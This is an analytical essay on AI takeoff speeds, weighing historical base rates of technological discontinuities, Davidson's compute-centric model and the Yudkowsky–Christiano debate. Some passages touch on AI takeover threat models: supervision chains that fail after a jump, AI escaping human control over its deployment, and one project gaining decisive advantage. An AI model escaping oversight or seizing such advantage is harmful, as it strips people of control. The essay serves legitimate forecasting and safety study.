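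Yudkowsky considered a similar objection in 2013, when he asked whether language and writing were gains that a species can make only once. He was willing to believe that our ancestors crossed such thresholds, but doubted that we have crossed all the big ones, since humans still can't perfectly transfer skills to each other or add hardware to their brains.

### The argument from brain size

Another version of the argument is that humans differ from other apes mainly in brain size. If so, a fairly modest increase in size led to an enormous increase in achievement, and adding hardware to an AI might do the same.

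Yudkowsky rejects this simple version. He attributes most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees to better organisation of the brain, or in computing terms, better algorithms. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, but an organ's size can change quickly under strong selection. If enlarging the brain of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, had been enough, he argues, humans would have evolved much sooner.

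He does conclude from the growth of our ancestors' brains that better algorithms must have made extra brain tissue more valuable. The brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets it do the same work with 19%. If additional thinking were worth little, later generations should have smaller brains and use the saved energy elsewhere, perhaps on the immune system. Our ancestors' brains grew instead, just as people can end up spending more on light in total when lighting gets cheaper.

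This is evidence that the returns to intelligence weren't falling sharply, and that evolution didn't need, say, a hundred times the hardware to get from *Australopithecus* to us, but it isn't evidence of a jump. Yudkowsky himself describes the growth of brain size over time as linear or moderately faster than linear, and says we can learn very little from it about how much ability a larger brain adds. Comparing living people doesn't help much either, because brain size has a correlation of about 0.3 with measured IQ, and childhood nutrition could explain some of that.

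AI Impacts adds that if more hardware were a cheap way to get much better AI, developers would already be using a great deal of it by the time they reached any given level of capability. A jump would require the opportunity to appear suddenly, for instance because someone found the first algorithm to make good use of large computers. According to a summary by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2021), where Yudkowsky works, Christiano thought that systems like GPT-3, a language model from 2020, were already essentially the right technology and needed steady scaling. Yudkowsky thought that nobody yet knew how to build AGI, and evidence about brain size can't settle which of them was right.

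### Choosing a reference class

People arguing about AI compare it to different things, which Yudkowsky calls "reference class tennis". A gradualist can point to bridges and computer chips, and Yudkowsky can point to fission and human evolution. Hanson prefers the few great accelerations in the history of growth, such as farming and industry. The inventor Ray Kurzweil looked to Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. One online commenter placed the arrival of superhuman AI among "beliefs in coming of a new world", none of which had come true.

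Each side claims to be taking the "outside view", predicting from the record of similar cases and ignoring the details of the case at hand. This can work well when the cases are much alike. For example, people predict when they will finish their Christmas shopping more accurately by recalling when they finished last year than by imagining the steps. Yudkowsky expects the method to do worse when the new case differs from the past cases more than those cases differ from each other. He also takes it as a warning sign when each person thinks a different class of past cases is obviously the right one.

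He proposes looking for the causes of a trend instead. He cites the economist Robert Lucas, who criticised forecasts based on the observed trade-off between inflation and unemployment. That trade-off had held while the Federal Reserve was trying to moderate inflation. When the policy changed, employers and workers changed their expectations, and the trade-off shifted. Similarly, a trend produced by human engineers may not continue if AI takes over the engineering.

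Yudkowsky also objects to treating past growth curves as random samples from one distribution that AI's curve will also come from. Chess programs, scientific output and brain evolution behaved differently because their causes differed. He argues that a good theory should explain all of them, and that just counting how many were smooth ignores most of the information in these cases.

Hanson answers that theories are too easy to invent. People are biased towards detailed stories about why their case is special, and errors in those stories add up, so people should first show that a new concept works on familiar problems. Yudkowsky concedes that complicated models are hard to fit to limited data. People also disagree about causes as readily as they do about reference classes. But Yudkowsky claims that when two sides disagree about causal theories, they can at least look for evidence that bears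 on them.

Philosophers call this difficulty the reference class problem. A woman may have one chance of dying this year as a fifty-year-old, another as a smoker and another as a keen cyclist. In *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007), Alan Hájek argues that the problem affects all the main theories of probability, including those that don't define probability as a frequency. His solution is to treat conditional probability as basic. On this view, a jump has one probability given that AI is a competitive commercial product and another given that it is a new kind of mind, and neither is derived from an unconditional probability. Both sides can therefore be right about their figures, but anyone planning for AI still has to decide which conditions to use.

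In *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on the AI Impacts count, recommends dropping the phrase "outside view". He found that people used it for many different methods, including extrapolating a trend, deferring to experts and distrusting claims that sound strange. Evidence that reference classes improve forecasts doesn't show that the other methods do, so he wants people to name the method they are using.

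### Telling better classes from worse

A reference class is more trustworthy if someone defined it before looking at how its members turned out. Sempere's roughly random selection of technologies comes closer to meeting this standard than AI Impacts' list of suspected jumps, and much closer than a handful of famous inventions.

Members of the comparison group should also share whatever is supposed to make progress smooth or sudden. Christiano's reasoning implies that jumps should be rarer where many people compete to improve something. Researchers could check this by sorting the 38 trends by how much money and effort went into each. If jumps were just as common where the most money and effort went, competition would be a poor reason to expect smooth progress in AI. Testing Yudkowsky's view would require a different list, of technologies that did nothing useful until some last part was in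 place. Researchers would record how much the first working version of each achieved within, say, a year. The bomb would score high and the Flyer low, and the rest of the list would show which was more typical.

The past cases used for comparison should measure the same kind of thing as the forecast. Bridge spans measure what engineers could build, while Christiano and Yudkowsky mostly disagree about AI's effects on the world. Smooth growth in bridge spans is therefore weak evidence about whether those effects will be smooth.

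If several reference classes pass these tests but lead to different forecasts, a forecaster should report the full range. Yudkowsky criticises Hanson for relying on a single class and so predicting the economy's future doubling time more precisely than anyone's knowledge allows. The range should include a forecast based on human evolution. Although evolution is a single case with the wrong kind of selection, no other known process has produced a general intelligence.

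## The case that takeoff can be fast without a discontinuity

A third view is that both cases so far are wrong to focus on whether there is a jump. People fear a fast takeoff because powerful AI could arrive before anyone has had time to adapt, and that would also happen if progress were smooth but fast enough.

In a discontinuous takeoff, AI switches abruptly to a new pattern of growth, which shows up as a step in what it can do or in how quickly it improves. A fast continuous takeoff needs only a single pattern of growth that becomes very steep. Writers on AI risk often conflated the two because the older scenario of an AI that redesigns itself seemed to involve both. But that scenario is mainly about what happens once AI is about as good as people at AI research. Yudkowsky and Christiano agree that progress would be extremely fast by then. The rate of progress therefore has to rise before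 then, but under this scenario it could rise either steadily or in one step. A step requires a further premise, such as that AI just below some threshold barely helps to improve AI, while AI just above it can keep improving AI on its own.

### From a fifth of the work to all of it

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), put numbers on continuous takeoff. He measures takeoff from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it could automate all of them. "Readily" means that organisations could profitably make the change within a year if they prioritised it. Even the starting point is far beyond an ordinary new product. About half of the world's annual output of $100 trillion pays for human labour, so a fifth of that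 work is worth roughly $10 trillion a year.

Davidson estimates a distance and then a speed. The distance is how much more effective compute it takes to train the second AI than the first. Effective compute is physical computation multiplied by the gain from better algorithms, so for the largest training run:

effective compute = quality of algorithms × computation per dollar × dollars spent

His best guess for the distance is a factor of 10,000, though he finds anything from 10 to 100 million plausible. The evidence is thin. Training GPT-3 took about 300 times as much computation as training GPT-2, and he guessed that two more improvements of that size might be enough, which would make the factor about 90,000. Comparisons with brain size suggest a smaller factor. People with brains 10% larger score about 5 IQ points higher, so a brain ten times larger might, "extrapolating heroically", add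 120 points, and a neural network ten times larger needs perhaps 100 times the training computation. The factor could also be larger, because AI may do a fifth of the work early on by memorising well and never tiring, and those strengths may help little with the rest.

To estimate the speed of takeoff, Davidson first assumes that people invest heavily but AI contributes nothing to its own development. The largest training run then grows about fivefold a year, slowing to about two and a half times a year once it can't take a bigger share of the world's chips. At the average pace, a 10,000-fold increase takes about eight years. In a more detailed simulation with additional bottlenecks, the same increase takes about 12 years, or about five if AI speeds up research and economic growth. Across 10,000 runs of the simulation, with inputs drawn from the ranges Davidson considers plausible, the median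 is about three years.

| Years from 20% to 100% | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, main assumptions | 0.8 | 2.9 | 12.5 |
| Simulation, AI easier to train | 0.5 | 1.7 | 6.1 |
| Davidson's own judgement | 0.3 | 3 | 20 |

The median requirement for training human-level AI, using the algorithms of 2020, is about 10³⁶ arithmetic operations in the first row and about 10³¹ in the second. The lower requirement also brings the median date of full automation forward from 2043 to about 2034. The model therefore implies that anyone who expects human-level AI sooner than Davidson did in 2023 should also expect a shorter takeoff. The required increase in training compute is smaller, and there is more room to achieve it quickly by giving one training run a larger share of the available chips.

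A slower takeoff can bring full automation sooner. If AI is useful to researchers long before it can replace them, it starts speeding up their work earlier. In *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, a post on the draft of the report, Davidson holds the difficulty of human-level AI fixed and finds that making takeoff two years shorter delays full automation by about three years.

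In the same post he gives about a 15% chance that takeoff lasts less than a year even without a discontinuity, and about a 60% chance that it lasts less than five years. When he later allowed for what the simulation left out, he added about ten percentage points to the chance of a takeoff under a year, mostly because AI might jump. So even for a takeoff that short, smooth growth accounts for more of his probability than jumps do. If he is roughly right, showing that technologies rarely jump would remove only the smaller part of the risk.

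### What the smoothness assumes

Davidson's model is not evidence that AI will avoid a jump, because he assumed smooth progress when he built it. He chose one amount of effective compute for training AI that can do 20% of tasks and another for AI that can do all of them, then interpolated between the two. In the model, training with slightly more effective compute therefore always produces AI that can do slightly more tasks.

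He also assumes that the methods of 2020 could have produced human-level AI with enough computation, and that better algorithms only reduce the amount needed. This rules out a new idea that makes possible what no amount of computation could have achieved before. Yudkowsky expects a jump mainly because he thinks such an idea may still be missing. Davidson acknowledges this limitation, but he found the specific arguments for discontinuities unconvincing. He gave about a 6% chance that AI would make more than ten years' worth of progress, at the earlier rate, in a single jump somewhere around human ability.

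The model comes closest to a jump when the factor is small. If it were 100 instead of 10,000, extra investment alone could cover it in two or three years. The only abrupt change in the model is in spending. Investors "wake up" when AI can automate about 6% of tasks, and money and researchers flow in faster from then on.

Other simplifications make takeoff look too quick. The simulation ignores the time needed to gather training data, deploy new systems and move displaced workers to other tasks. Davidson lengthened his estimates by about 30% to allow for such delays, and described his probabilities as "still massively in flux". The figure of three years is best read as an estimate of what happens if the distance is moderate and investment keeps growing. It was hard to get a takeoff of more than ten years from the model unless human-level AI needed at least 10³⁸ operations, a hundred times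 his median. That result is more useful than the median itself, because people who expect decades of gradual change can see from it how hard they have to believe the problem is.

### Jumps and changes of pace

Jumps and faster progress often came together in AI Impacts' count, which is some reason to look at speed as well as jumps. In the case of the Pyramid of Djoser, Grace considers the change of rate more basic than the jump. The tallest structures had taken seven thousand years to go from 5 metres to 13. Djoser reached 62.5 metres, and within about a century four more record-breaking pyramids had raised the height to 146.5. The superconductor of 1987 was likewise one of a series of discoveries that raised the record temperature for superconductivity from around 30 kelvin in 1986 to about 125 by 1988.

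Of the 15 trends with a sharp change of pace, 14 also jumped, which seems to count against the view that AI will accelerate without jumping. But part of this link may come from the way AI Impacts measured jumps. Suppose a technology suddenly starts improving ten times as fast, and the next record comes 12 years later. That record reflects 120 years of progress at the old rate, when only 12 were expected, so it is 108 years ahead of trend. That is enough to count as a large discontinuity, even if the technology improved a little every day.

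The intensity of the brightest artificial light is an extreme example. It had been growing by around 0.5% a year, then grew by an average of 90% a year for the 65 years after 1943. One year of growth at the new rate equaled nearly 129 years at the old one. A researcher who took a single measurement a year after the change would see a jump of more than a century of progress at the old rate, while daily measurements would show a sharp bend in the growth curve.

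The land speed record's rate of progress changed suddenly and enormously, but drivers set new records so often that none was very far ahead of the average pace over the whole period. If the researchers had instead expected each short burst of progress to continue, they would have found several moderate discontinuities. AI companies release models every few months, so a large acceleration in AI could well follow the same pattern, with no single model far ahead of the one before.

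A burst of fast progress also doesn't always last. After the Egyptian pyramids, nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years. Even so, it would be only weakly reassuring if AI didn't jump, because the same acceleration might happen in small steps.

### How the assumed curve decides whether there is a jump

The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. That put it centuries ahead of an exponential trend but little more than a decade ahead of a hyperbolic one, because the hyperbolic trend predicted much more progress per year by then.

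An exponential curve grows by the same percentage every year. At 1% a year, a fivefold increase takes about 162 years and a hundredfold increase about 463, so a bigger leap always puts a technology many more years ahead of the trend. A hyperbola becomes vertical at a definite date, and in the simplest case size is proportional to one divided by the time left before that date. If 12 years are left, a ship five times too big for the trend is 9.6 years early, and one a hundred times too big is 11.9 years early. No ship could be more than 12 years early, because the curve reaches unlimited size by then, which is why Grace remarks that the *Great Eastern*'s lead over the hyperbola couldn't have been much larger.

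The two trends in British warship size contained eight and eleven discontinuities on the usual assumptions, but none when measured against the hyperbola. The hyperbola fitted the earlier data better, but it predicted infinite size by the late 1860s. Anyone who uses it to explain away the jump has to accept that it failed as a forecast within about a decade. The exponential trend predicted growth that was too slow. It implied that a larger ship was centuries away, but on many measures one came after about forty years.

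The same choice arises with world output. On the simplest hyperbola, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Growth that doubled output in four years, then in two, then in one would count as slow takeoff under Christiano's test, but if the pattern continued, output would become infinite eight years after the first doubling began. Real limits would intervene before then, as they did for ships, but the curve would be smooth until they did.

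Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* uses historical estimates of world output to compare successive doubling times. In the four doublings between 1100 and 1913, each took between roughly a third and a half as long as the one before. Over the five doublings since 1913, growth has been closer to exponential, and the latest doubling took 19 years. A four-year doubling caused by AI would be a dramatic break from the past century's growth, but it could look like a return to the longer trend of accelerating growth. A forecast that AI will "stay on trend" is therefore vague unless it specifies which trend.

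### Does "continuous" still rule anything out?

Critics can fairly ask what "continuous" excludes if it covers a curve that ends in a vertical line. Even if a program gained overwhelming power within a millisecond, someone with precise enough measurements could draw a smooth line through that millisecond. On the timescale of human evolution, the whole path from pointed sticks to superintelligence would look like a single step.

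In practice, whether AI progress counts as a jump depends on how its speed compares with the time people need to notice a new system, learn from it and respond. By that standard, a change that takes a millisecond is a jump even if it is smooth, but a smooth change over three years isn't, because people could study each generation of AI before the next arrived, even if they had to hurry.

Whether progress is smooth matters even when takeoff is fast. In some proposals for controlling advanced AI, a system that people already trust helps supervise a slightly stronger one, which then helps supervise the next. This method needs the steps to be small, but they can happen quickly. It might work during a smooth takeoff lasting months and fail after one large jump, because the last trusted system would be too far behind to judge the new one.

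How much warning people get also depends on whether they watch AI's capabilities or its effects. In *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson expects about three years between AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could do all of them. He expects people to take about ten years to go from using AI in 20% of tasks to using it in more than 95%, provided that it stays under human control. If it didn't, its effects could arrive very suddenly once people no longer decided where it was used. He gives about a 15% chance that AI will be adding less than $3 trillion a year to the economy when it first becomes able to disempower humanity.

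Kokotajlo argues in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that a smooth takeoff could also leave one project far ahead, perhaps far enough to take control of the world. In his scenario, the leading AI companies stop publishing their discoveries but keep learning from everyone else's. The front-runner begins a year ahead, and spying and leaks cut its lead to six months. By then innovation is so fast that six months is worth as much as a lead of 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution. He considered this outcome likely enough to take seriously, though not guaranteed or necessarily even probable.

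If capability, on some suitable measure, doubles every year, a project six months ahead is 1.4 times as capable as its rival. If it doubles every three months, the same lead makes the project four times as capable, and if it doubles every month, 64 times. The gap grows without a discontinuity in either project's progress. It stops growing if rivals catch up faster as progress speeds up. For example, if the lead shrank from six months to two weeks while the doubling time fell from a year to a month, the leader would still be only about 1.4 times as capable. So the danger Kokotajlo describes depends on whether the leaking of secrets, and rivals' ability to use them, speed up as much as AI research does.

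## Turning the historical record into a probability for AI

Someone who accepts other technologies as a fair comparison still has to turn their history into a probability. The same 38 trends can yield anything from about 1% to more than 20%, depending on what one counts. Grace gave three rates for large robust discontinuities, which are jumps of more than a century's progress that clearly broke an established trend. On average, a trend had 0.001 of them per year. They made up 1.4% of new data points and accounted for 14% of total progress. Among trends that had at least one, the rates were 0.002 per year, 4.9% of data points and 38% of progress.

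If these rates carry over to AI unchanged, they give the following probabilities:

| Question | Calculation | All trends | Trends with at least one jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will one chosen measure of AI jump within ten years? | 1 − 0.999¹⁰ | 1% | 2% |
| Will any of ten independent measures jump within ten years? | 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ | 10% | 18% |
| Will any of the next 17 records on a measure be a jump? | 1 − 0.986¹⁷ | 21% | 57% |
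| Will AI reach a particular level of ability in a jump? | share of progress | 14% | 38% |

The last column is for someone who already has reason to think AI is the kind of technology that jumps. The figures in both columns are probably too high, because AI Impacts searched for trends that might contain jumps.

### Counting by the year

The yearly rate suits a forecaster who has chosen one measure of AI and wants to know how likely it is to jump by a certain date. If the chance of a jump is 0.1% each year, the chance over ten years is about 1%.

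This treats all years alike, but nine of the ten events happened after 1850, and some of the trends go back thousands of years. The 38 trends contain 14 large robust discontinuities. Three are from the Pyramid of Djoser, which broke overlapping records for height, and the other 11 have happened since 1800. If every trend had covered the full 220 years from 1800 to 2020, the rate would be 0.13% per trend per year. Many covered much less, so the modern rate must be higher. But it doesn't seem to be rising, since seven of the nine robust events since 1900, including the smaller ones, happened by 1960.

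The estimate also depends on how the rates are averaged. Grace's 0.001, or 0.1% a year, is the average of each trend's own rate, so a trend with fifty years of data counts as much as one with five thousand. AI Impacts also calculated a rate by pooling the years of all the trends. That rate was only about 0.02% a year for discontinuities of every size, a fifth of Grace's figure for the large robust ones alone. The pooled rate is so low because a few trends begin with many thousands of years of poor data. The altitude trend, for example, starts around 350,000 BC.

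Sempere had the same difficulty in *A prior for technological discontinuities*. Among the technologies that had a big jump, the average wait from first mention to first jump was 1,055 years, which implies a rate of about 0.1% a year. When he left out printing and counted from 1750, or from when the technology began if that was later, the average wait fell to 88 years and the rate rose to about 1% a year. For a technology that will jump at some point, these two changes raise the chance of a jump in a given decade from 1% to about 10%.

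### Counting several measures at once

A forecaster might instead ask whether AI will jump on any of the measures that people care about. With ten independent measures, ten years contain a hundred chances for a jump, and the probability rises to about 10%. If a single new model would put either all ten measures ahead of trend or none of them, they effectively count as one, and the probability falls back to 1%.

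The historical trends were not independent. Ten events caused the 14 large robust discontinuities, because some events broke several records at once. Four of the ten occurred in the three trends for speed across the Atlantic. If jumps were equally likely in every trend, those three would have had about one. Measures of AI probably overlap at least as much, because the same model can set records in mathematics, programming and science on the day it is released.

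It is harder to tell whether some trends are more prone to jumps than others. Scattering 14 jumps at random over 38 trends would give about 12 trends at least one jump and about two trends more than one, which is what AI Impacts found. The large robust jumps are therefore consistent with a common rate across all the trends, though 14 is too few to be sure. A common rate fits the full set of 88 discontinuities much less well, because random scattering would have left about four trends without any, and 18 had none. At least for the smaller jumps, it matters a lot which past trends AI resembles.

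In a reply to a comment on his post, Sempere sorted his 50 technologies into broad and narrow ones and found big discontinuities in 24% of each group. A broad field such as robotics contains many technologies, so if each had its own separate chance of jumping, the broad group should have had more jumps. He suggested that broad fields may offer more opportunities for a breakthrough, but that each breakthrough moves the whole field less. This is a reason not to multiply the probability of a jump in AI by the number of things AI can do.

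### Counting by the record

The rate per data point gives a higher probability of a jump than the yearly rate because AI sets records so often. At one record every four months, AI sets 17 records in just under six years. The chance that none of the 17 is a jump is 0.986¹⁷, or about 79%, so the chance of at least one jump is about 21%. The yearly rate gives about 0.6% over six years.

The gap comes from the time between data points. If 1.4% of data points and 0.1% of years contained a jump, new data points came very roughly every 14 years. More can change in 14 years than in the four months between AI releases. The designer of a bridge that breaks a ten-year-old record may draw on a decade of new materials and theory, whereas a company that releases a model every few months divides the same improvement into many small steps. I therefore expect the chance of a jump per AI release to be well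 below 1.4%. But the yearly rate could easily be too low, because more research now goes into AI in a year than went into most of these technologies in a decade. So I would treat 21% and 0.6% as the ends of a range.

### The share of progress

If AI reaches a particular level of ability, such as being able to do a researcher's job, 14% is the estimated chance that it gets there by a jump rather than by ordinary steps. The estimate doesn't involve a date. If jumps cover 14% of the distance a trend travels, a point chosen at random along the way has a 14% chance of falling inside a jump.

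This figure of 14% is ten times the jumps' 1.4% share of data points because the average jump covers more than eleven times the distance of an ordinary record. Explosives are the extreme case. Their power per unit of weight rose from about 0.5 to 2 times that of TNT over a thousand years, then to about 4,500 times with the first nuclear weapons. Measured in doublings, that one step made up about 85% of all progress to that point. It covered almost any level of explosive power that someone in 1940 might have worried about.

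The 14% is an average over two very different groups of trends. About two-thirds of the trends had no large robust discontinuity, and in the rest such jumps accounted for 38% of progress. The 14% is therefore close to a one-in-three chance that AI belongs to the second group, multiplied by a 38% chance that the level in question then falls inside a jump.

Someone who uses the 14% also assumes that a jump is as likely at the chosen level as at any other. Yudkowsky would object, since he expects the jump to come close to the point where AI can do what people do. The choice of scale matters less here than elsewhere. When Grace measured progress on a logarithmic scale, so that each doubling counts equally, the share from large robust jumps was 16%.

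### Why years of progress are a poor unit for AI

For all of these rates, a large jump means a hundred years of earlier progress at once, and a moderate jump means ten. These thresholds work tolerably for bridges and ships, which improved by a percent or so a year. But suppose that AI's time horizon, the length of task it can complete, doubles every four months. Ten years of progress is then 30 doublings, or a factor of about a billion. For a moderate jump, a model that could do one-hour tasks would have to be followed by one that could do billion-hour tasks, each more than 100,000 years of continuous work. A large jump would take 300 doublings, a factor of about 10⁹⁰.

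The most famous jumps in history would look small on such a trend. A fivefold leap like the *Great Eastern*'s would equal nine months of progress. The George Washington Bridge would be less than four months ahead of the trend. Even the 2,250-fold leap from chemical to nuclear explosives would equal 3.7 years of progress, too little to count as a moderate discontinuity.

A commenter on *A prior for technological discontinuities* reached a similar result for spending. He imagined that the American government had secretly been running an AI project on the scale of the Manhattan Project for five years, and that it finished the next day. He estimated its cost at about $1 trillion, compared with about $100 million for the largest known projects. At the rate AI training was then growing, this 10,000-fold leap would have been slightly less than four years ahead of trend, and he doubted that AI Impacts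 would have counted it as even a small discontinuity. He took this as a reason to think that spending on AI wouldn't jump. I think it's a better reason to distrust measuring jumps in years ahead of trend, since a secret project 10,000 times the size of any other is what people who worry about jumps have in mind.

As with the George Washington Bridge, the size of a jump in years depends on how one extends the trend. In *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, Sempere measured jumps in the record time for travelling around the world. The record that an aeroplane set in 1931 was 11 years ahead of a trend in which the record falls by a fixed number of days each year, and 40.5 years ahead of one in which it falls by a fixed percentage. Yuri Gagarin's orbit of the Earth in 1961 cut the record from almost 33 hours to 108 minutes, which was one year ahead of the first kind of trend and 27.5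 years ahead of the second.

Gagarin's flight looks so unremarkable on the first trend because a travel time can't fall below zero. The record had been dropping by about six hours a year, so the trend would have reached zero within five and a half years of the previous record. Sempere counted four years between that record and Gagarin's flight, so even an instantaneous trip would have been less than a year and a half early. A test of AI with a maximum score of 100% has the same problem. If the best models score 80% and gain ten points a year, no model can be more than two years ahead of the trend.

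### Scaling the threshold to the trend

One remedy is to measure a jump as a multiple. If bridge spans grew by about 1.1% a year, they roughly tripled in a century. By that standard, an AI model would be a large discontinuity if its time horizon were three times as long as the trend predicted, which would put it about six months ahead of the trend if time horizons double every four months. But many more ordinary releases would meet this lower threshold, and it would have no known base rate until someone recounted the historical jumps in the same way. The George Washington Bridge, for example, would no longer count, because it was less than twice as long as its predecessor.

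Researchers could also compare each step with the earlier steps in the same trend. A step ten times the usual size would then be remarkable in any technology, fast or slow. Grace suggested studying the sizes of all the steps in a trend, including the small ones, to see whether they follow a pattern. If they do, researchers could estimate the chance of a very large step in AI from AI's own small ones.

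Sempere used a simpler measure for the *Great Eastern*, which was how long everyone else took to catch up. Nobody built a longer ship until 1899, so he put it about 40 years ahead. This measure doesn't require a trend line. For AI, it would be the number of months before a rival matched a new model, which is close to what people want to know when they worry that one company could get far ahead. But nobody can calculate it until the rival has caught up.

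METR (2025), which tests the abilities of AI systems, scaled its threshold to the pace of the trend. It asked forecasters what would follow if AI progress became three times as fast. If the doubling time had been four months, there would then be nine doublings a year instead of three. AI would be two years ahead of the old trend after one year and ten years ahead after five, possibly without any single model standing out. METR's threshold therefore detects the fast continuous takeoff that AI Impacts' threshold misses, but it could miss a single leap followed by a return to the old pace.

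I think a forecaster should report both a multiple and a change of pace, since each can happen without the other. The historical base rate for years of progress is better documented than the base rate for either of these, which is probably why people keep using that unit even though it fits AI badly.

### What changed in 2020

In 2018, AI Impacts called the base rate of large discontinuities "extremely low". When Grace reported the finished count two years later, she no longer thought jumps were as rare. Many of the early suggestions had turned out not to be jumps, and there were few other promising ones, so she had inferred that there weren't many to find. The group then received better suggestions and came across many discontinuities where it hadn't been looking for them, so she concluded that the early searches had been ineffective. The group's more systematic method also found many departures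 from trend that don't look remarkable to the naked eye, and she was less sure how much those matter.

The phrase still appears in a version of the 2018 argument that AI Impacts last updated in May 2020, a month after Grace's report superseded the evidence for it. Whether the phrase is still fair depends on which of the three rates is meant. A 0.1% chance per year on one measure is very low, but a 14% chance of reaching a given level of ability in a jump is not. Someone who starts from 14% needs much less persuading that AI will jump.

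The 2018 claim was about measures that people naturally want to improve, and it has held up better for those measures. Of the 16 trends for product features, such as the size of a ship, 11 had a large discontinuity, robust or not, while none of the six trends for a product's overall performance had one. If each of those six had the same 39% chance as the 38 trends together, there would be only about a 5% chance that none had a large discontinuity, so the difference is probably real. AI Impacts also found no discontinuities in the three trends that tried to measure a technology's value after allowing for its costs, though it may have missed some because such trends are hard to measure. The default probability is therefore lowest for the usefulness of AI as a whole, which is what Christiano's argument is about, and higher for any single feature.

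### How strong the evidence about AI would have to be

The base rate is only a starting point, and Bayes' rule gives the size of the adjustment for evidence about AI itself. The rule is easiest to use with odds, meaning the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't:

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | jump) / P(evidence | no jump)

The fraction on the right measures the strength of the evidence. If the evidence is six times as likely when AI is going to jump as when it isn't, the odds of a jump are multiplied by six.

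A probability of 1% is odds of 1 to 99, so evidence needs a strength of 99 to bring it to even odds. At 14%, the odds are 14 to 86, and a strength of about 6 is enough. At 21%, a strength of less than 4 is enough. Two people could therefore agree on how unusual AI is and still disagree about whether it will probably jump, because one started from the yearly rate and the other from the share of progress.

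The historical data give some idea of how much one fact about a trend can change the odds of a discontinuity. Thirteen of the 20 trends with a discontinuity of any size were for product features, compared with three of the 18 trends without one. So learning that a trend is for a product feature multiplies the odds of a discontinuity by (13/20) / (3/18), or 3.9. Evidence of that strength would raise a 1% prior to about 4% and a 14% prior to about 39%. Learning that a trend is for a product's overall performance roughly halves the odds.

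Grace reports that ten trends sometimes looked linear and sometimes exponential, and that all ten had discontinuities. This pattern may not help predict whether an irregular trend will jump, because a jump can itself make a trend look irregular.

The arguments that AI differs from other technologies also overlap. If "AI is general" and "a small change made humans far more capable than chimpanzees" were independent pieces of evidence that each multiplied the odds of a jump by 10, together they would raise a 1% probability to about 50%. But if the second is mainly an illustration of the first, together they multiply the odds by not much more than 10, and the probability ends up closer to 9%.

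*We're already living in a sci-fi world* suggests using the base rate of advances within AI, because physical engineering may not be a good comparison. But AI has so little history that this rate is hard to estimate. AI Impacts' chess ratings, for example, run from 1984 to 2018 and contain no jump of ten years or more. That record barely distinguishes a true rate of 0.1% a year from one of 1%, because 34 years would pass without a jump about 97% of the time at the lower rate and 71% of the time at the higher one.

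### Estimates that people have published

In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, Sempere derived a probability for AI from a historical count. He started from a chance of about 10% that a technology ever has a large robust discontinuity, and raised it to about 30% for AI. This moves the odds from 1:9 to 3:7, so he treated the evidence about AI as multiplying the odds by about 4. He also guessed that if AI is going to jump, the jump has about a 2% chance of happening each year. This puts the probability of a jump in the next ten years at only 5.5%, up from about 1% before the adjustment.

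He said that he hadn't made the adjustment in a principled way, and that more thought might change it substantially. One reason he gave for it was that GPT-3 was perhaps a discontinuity for language models. A commenter disagreed, because GPT-3 had followed a known relationship between a model's performance and the resources that go into it. Another pointed out that GPT-3 had ten times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) as the largest model four months earlier. If the first commenter is right, one of the reasons for 30% no longer holds.

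Davidson estimates a probability of about 6% for a jump of more than ten years around human ability. Someone who starts from 1% would need evidence that multiplies the odds by about 6 to reach that estimate, and so would have to find AI quite unusual. Someone who starts from 14% would reach it by deciding that AI is less likely to jump than the average trend.

*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, from the Modeling Transformative AI Risk project, tries to break the adjustment into parts that people can argue about separately. It covers jumps around the time AI reaches roughly human level, excluding any that come from AI improving itself. If developers are waiting for enough hardware, the chance of a jump depends on whether AI with slightly too little computing power is almost as capable. If they are waiting for better software, the last step could produce a jump in two ways. It might supply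 a missing part without which the rest hardly works, as with a copy of a human brain that is 99% finished. Or there might be so few breakthroughs left that each accounts for a large share of the remaining progress.

The project's explanation of this part of the model doesn't give a probability, but one can be calculated from two estimates. Suppose software is what developers are waiting for, there is a 5% chance of a missing part, and otherwise there is a 10% chance that few enough breakthroughs remain to cause a jump. The probability of a jump is then 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10, or about 15%. If the estimates are 20% and 25% instead, it is 40%. People who disagree about the total can at least find out which estimate they disagree about.

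The second number depends on how many breakthroughs remain. The project counts three major approaches in AI so far and perhaps ten times as many decent-sized breakthroughs. It would consider at most two new approaches and nine breakthroughs a small number remaining. It also quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who named four conceptual advances that AI still needed. In the model, all breakthroughs are about equal in size, so the last would cover a quarter of the distance if four remained and 2% if fifty did. However, each of Russell's four may stand for a whole series of smaller ones, and the project had not yet settled on what counts as a breakthrough.

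## Whether AI's generality sets it apart

Most of the trends that AI Impacts studied follow one narrow quantity, such as the span of a bridge or the size of a ship. AI developers want systems that can do many kinds of work, and people draw opposite conclusions from this. If each skill improves separately, a jump in one will barely affect AI as a whole. If a single discovery could improve most skills together, a jump in AI might be broader than any jump in bridge spans or ship sizes.

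### When narrow jumps average out

The historical count somewhat supports the idea that broader measures are smoother. Grace found that the 16 trends for product features averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, while the other 22 metrics averaged 0.7. For large discontinuities, the averages were 2 and 0.3. Two trends in the size of British warships accounted for 19 of the roughly 74 discontinuities in product features, and those 19 disappear if one expects hyperbolic growth. Without those two trends, the average for product features would still be about 3.9.

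This is only an indirect test of breadth. The 22 other metrics include broad ones, such as deaths from syphilis in the United States, but also the highest temperature of superconduction, which is as narrow as bridge span. Grace also suggests that features may be easier to measure, which would make their jumps easier to find. She expected narrower trends to be jumpier, but wasn't sure this made sense. For example, she expected the top speed of Volkswagens to jump more than that of cars, and the top speed of cars to jump more than that of all transport.

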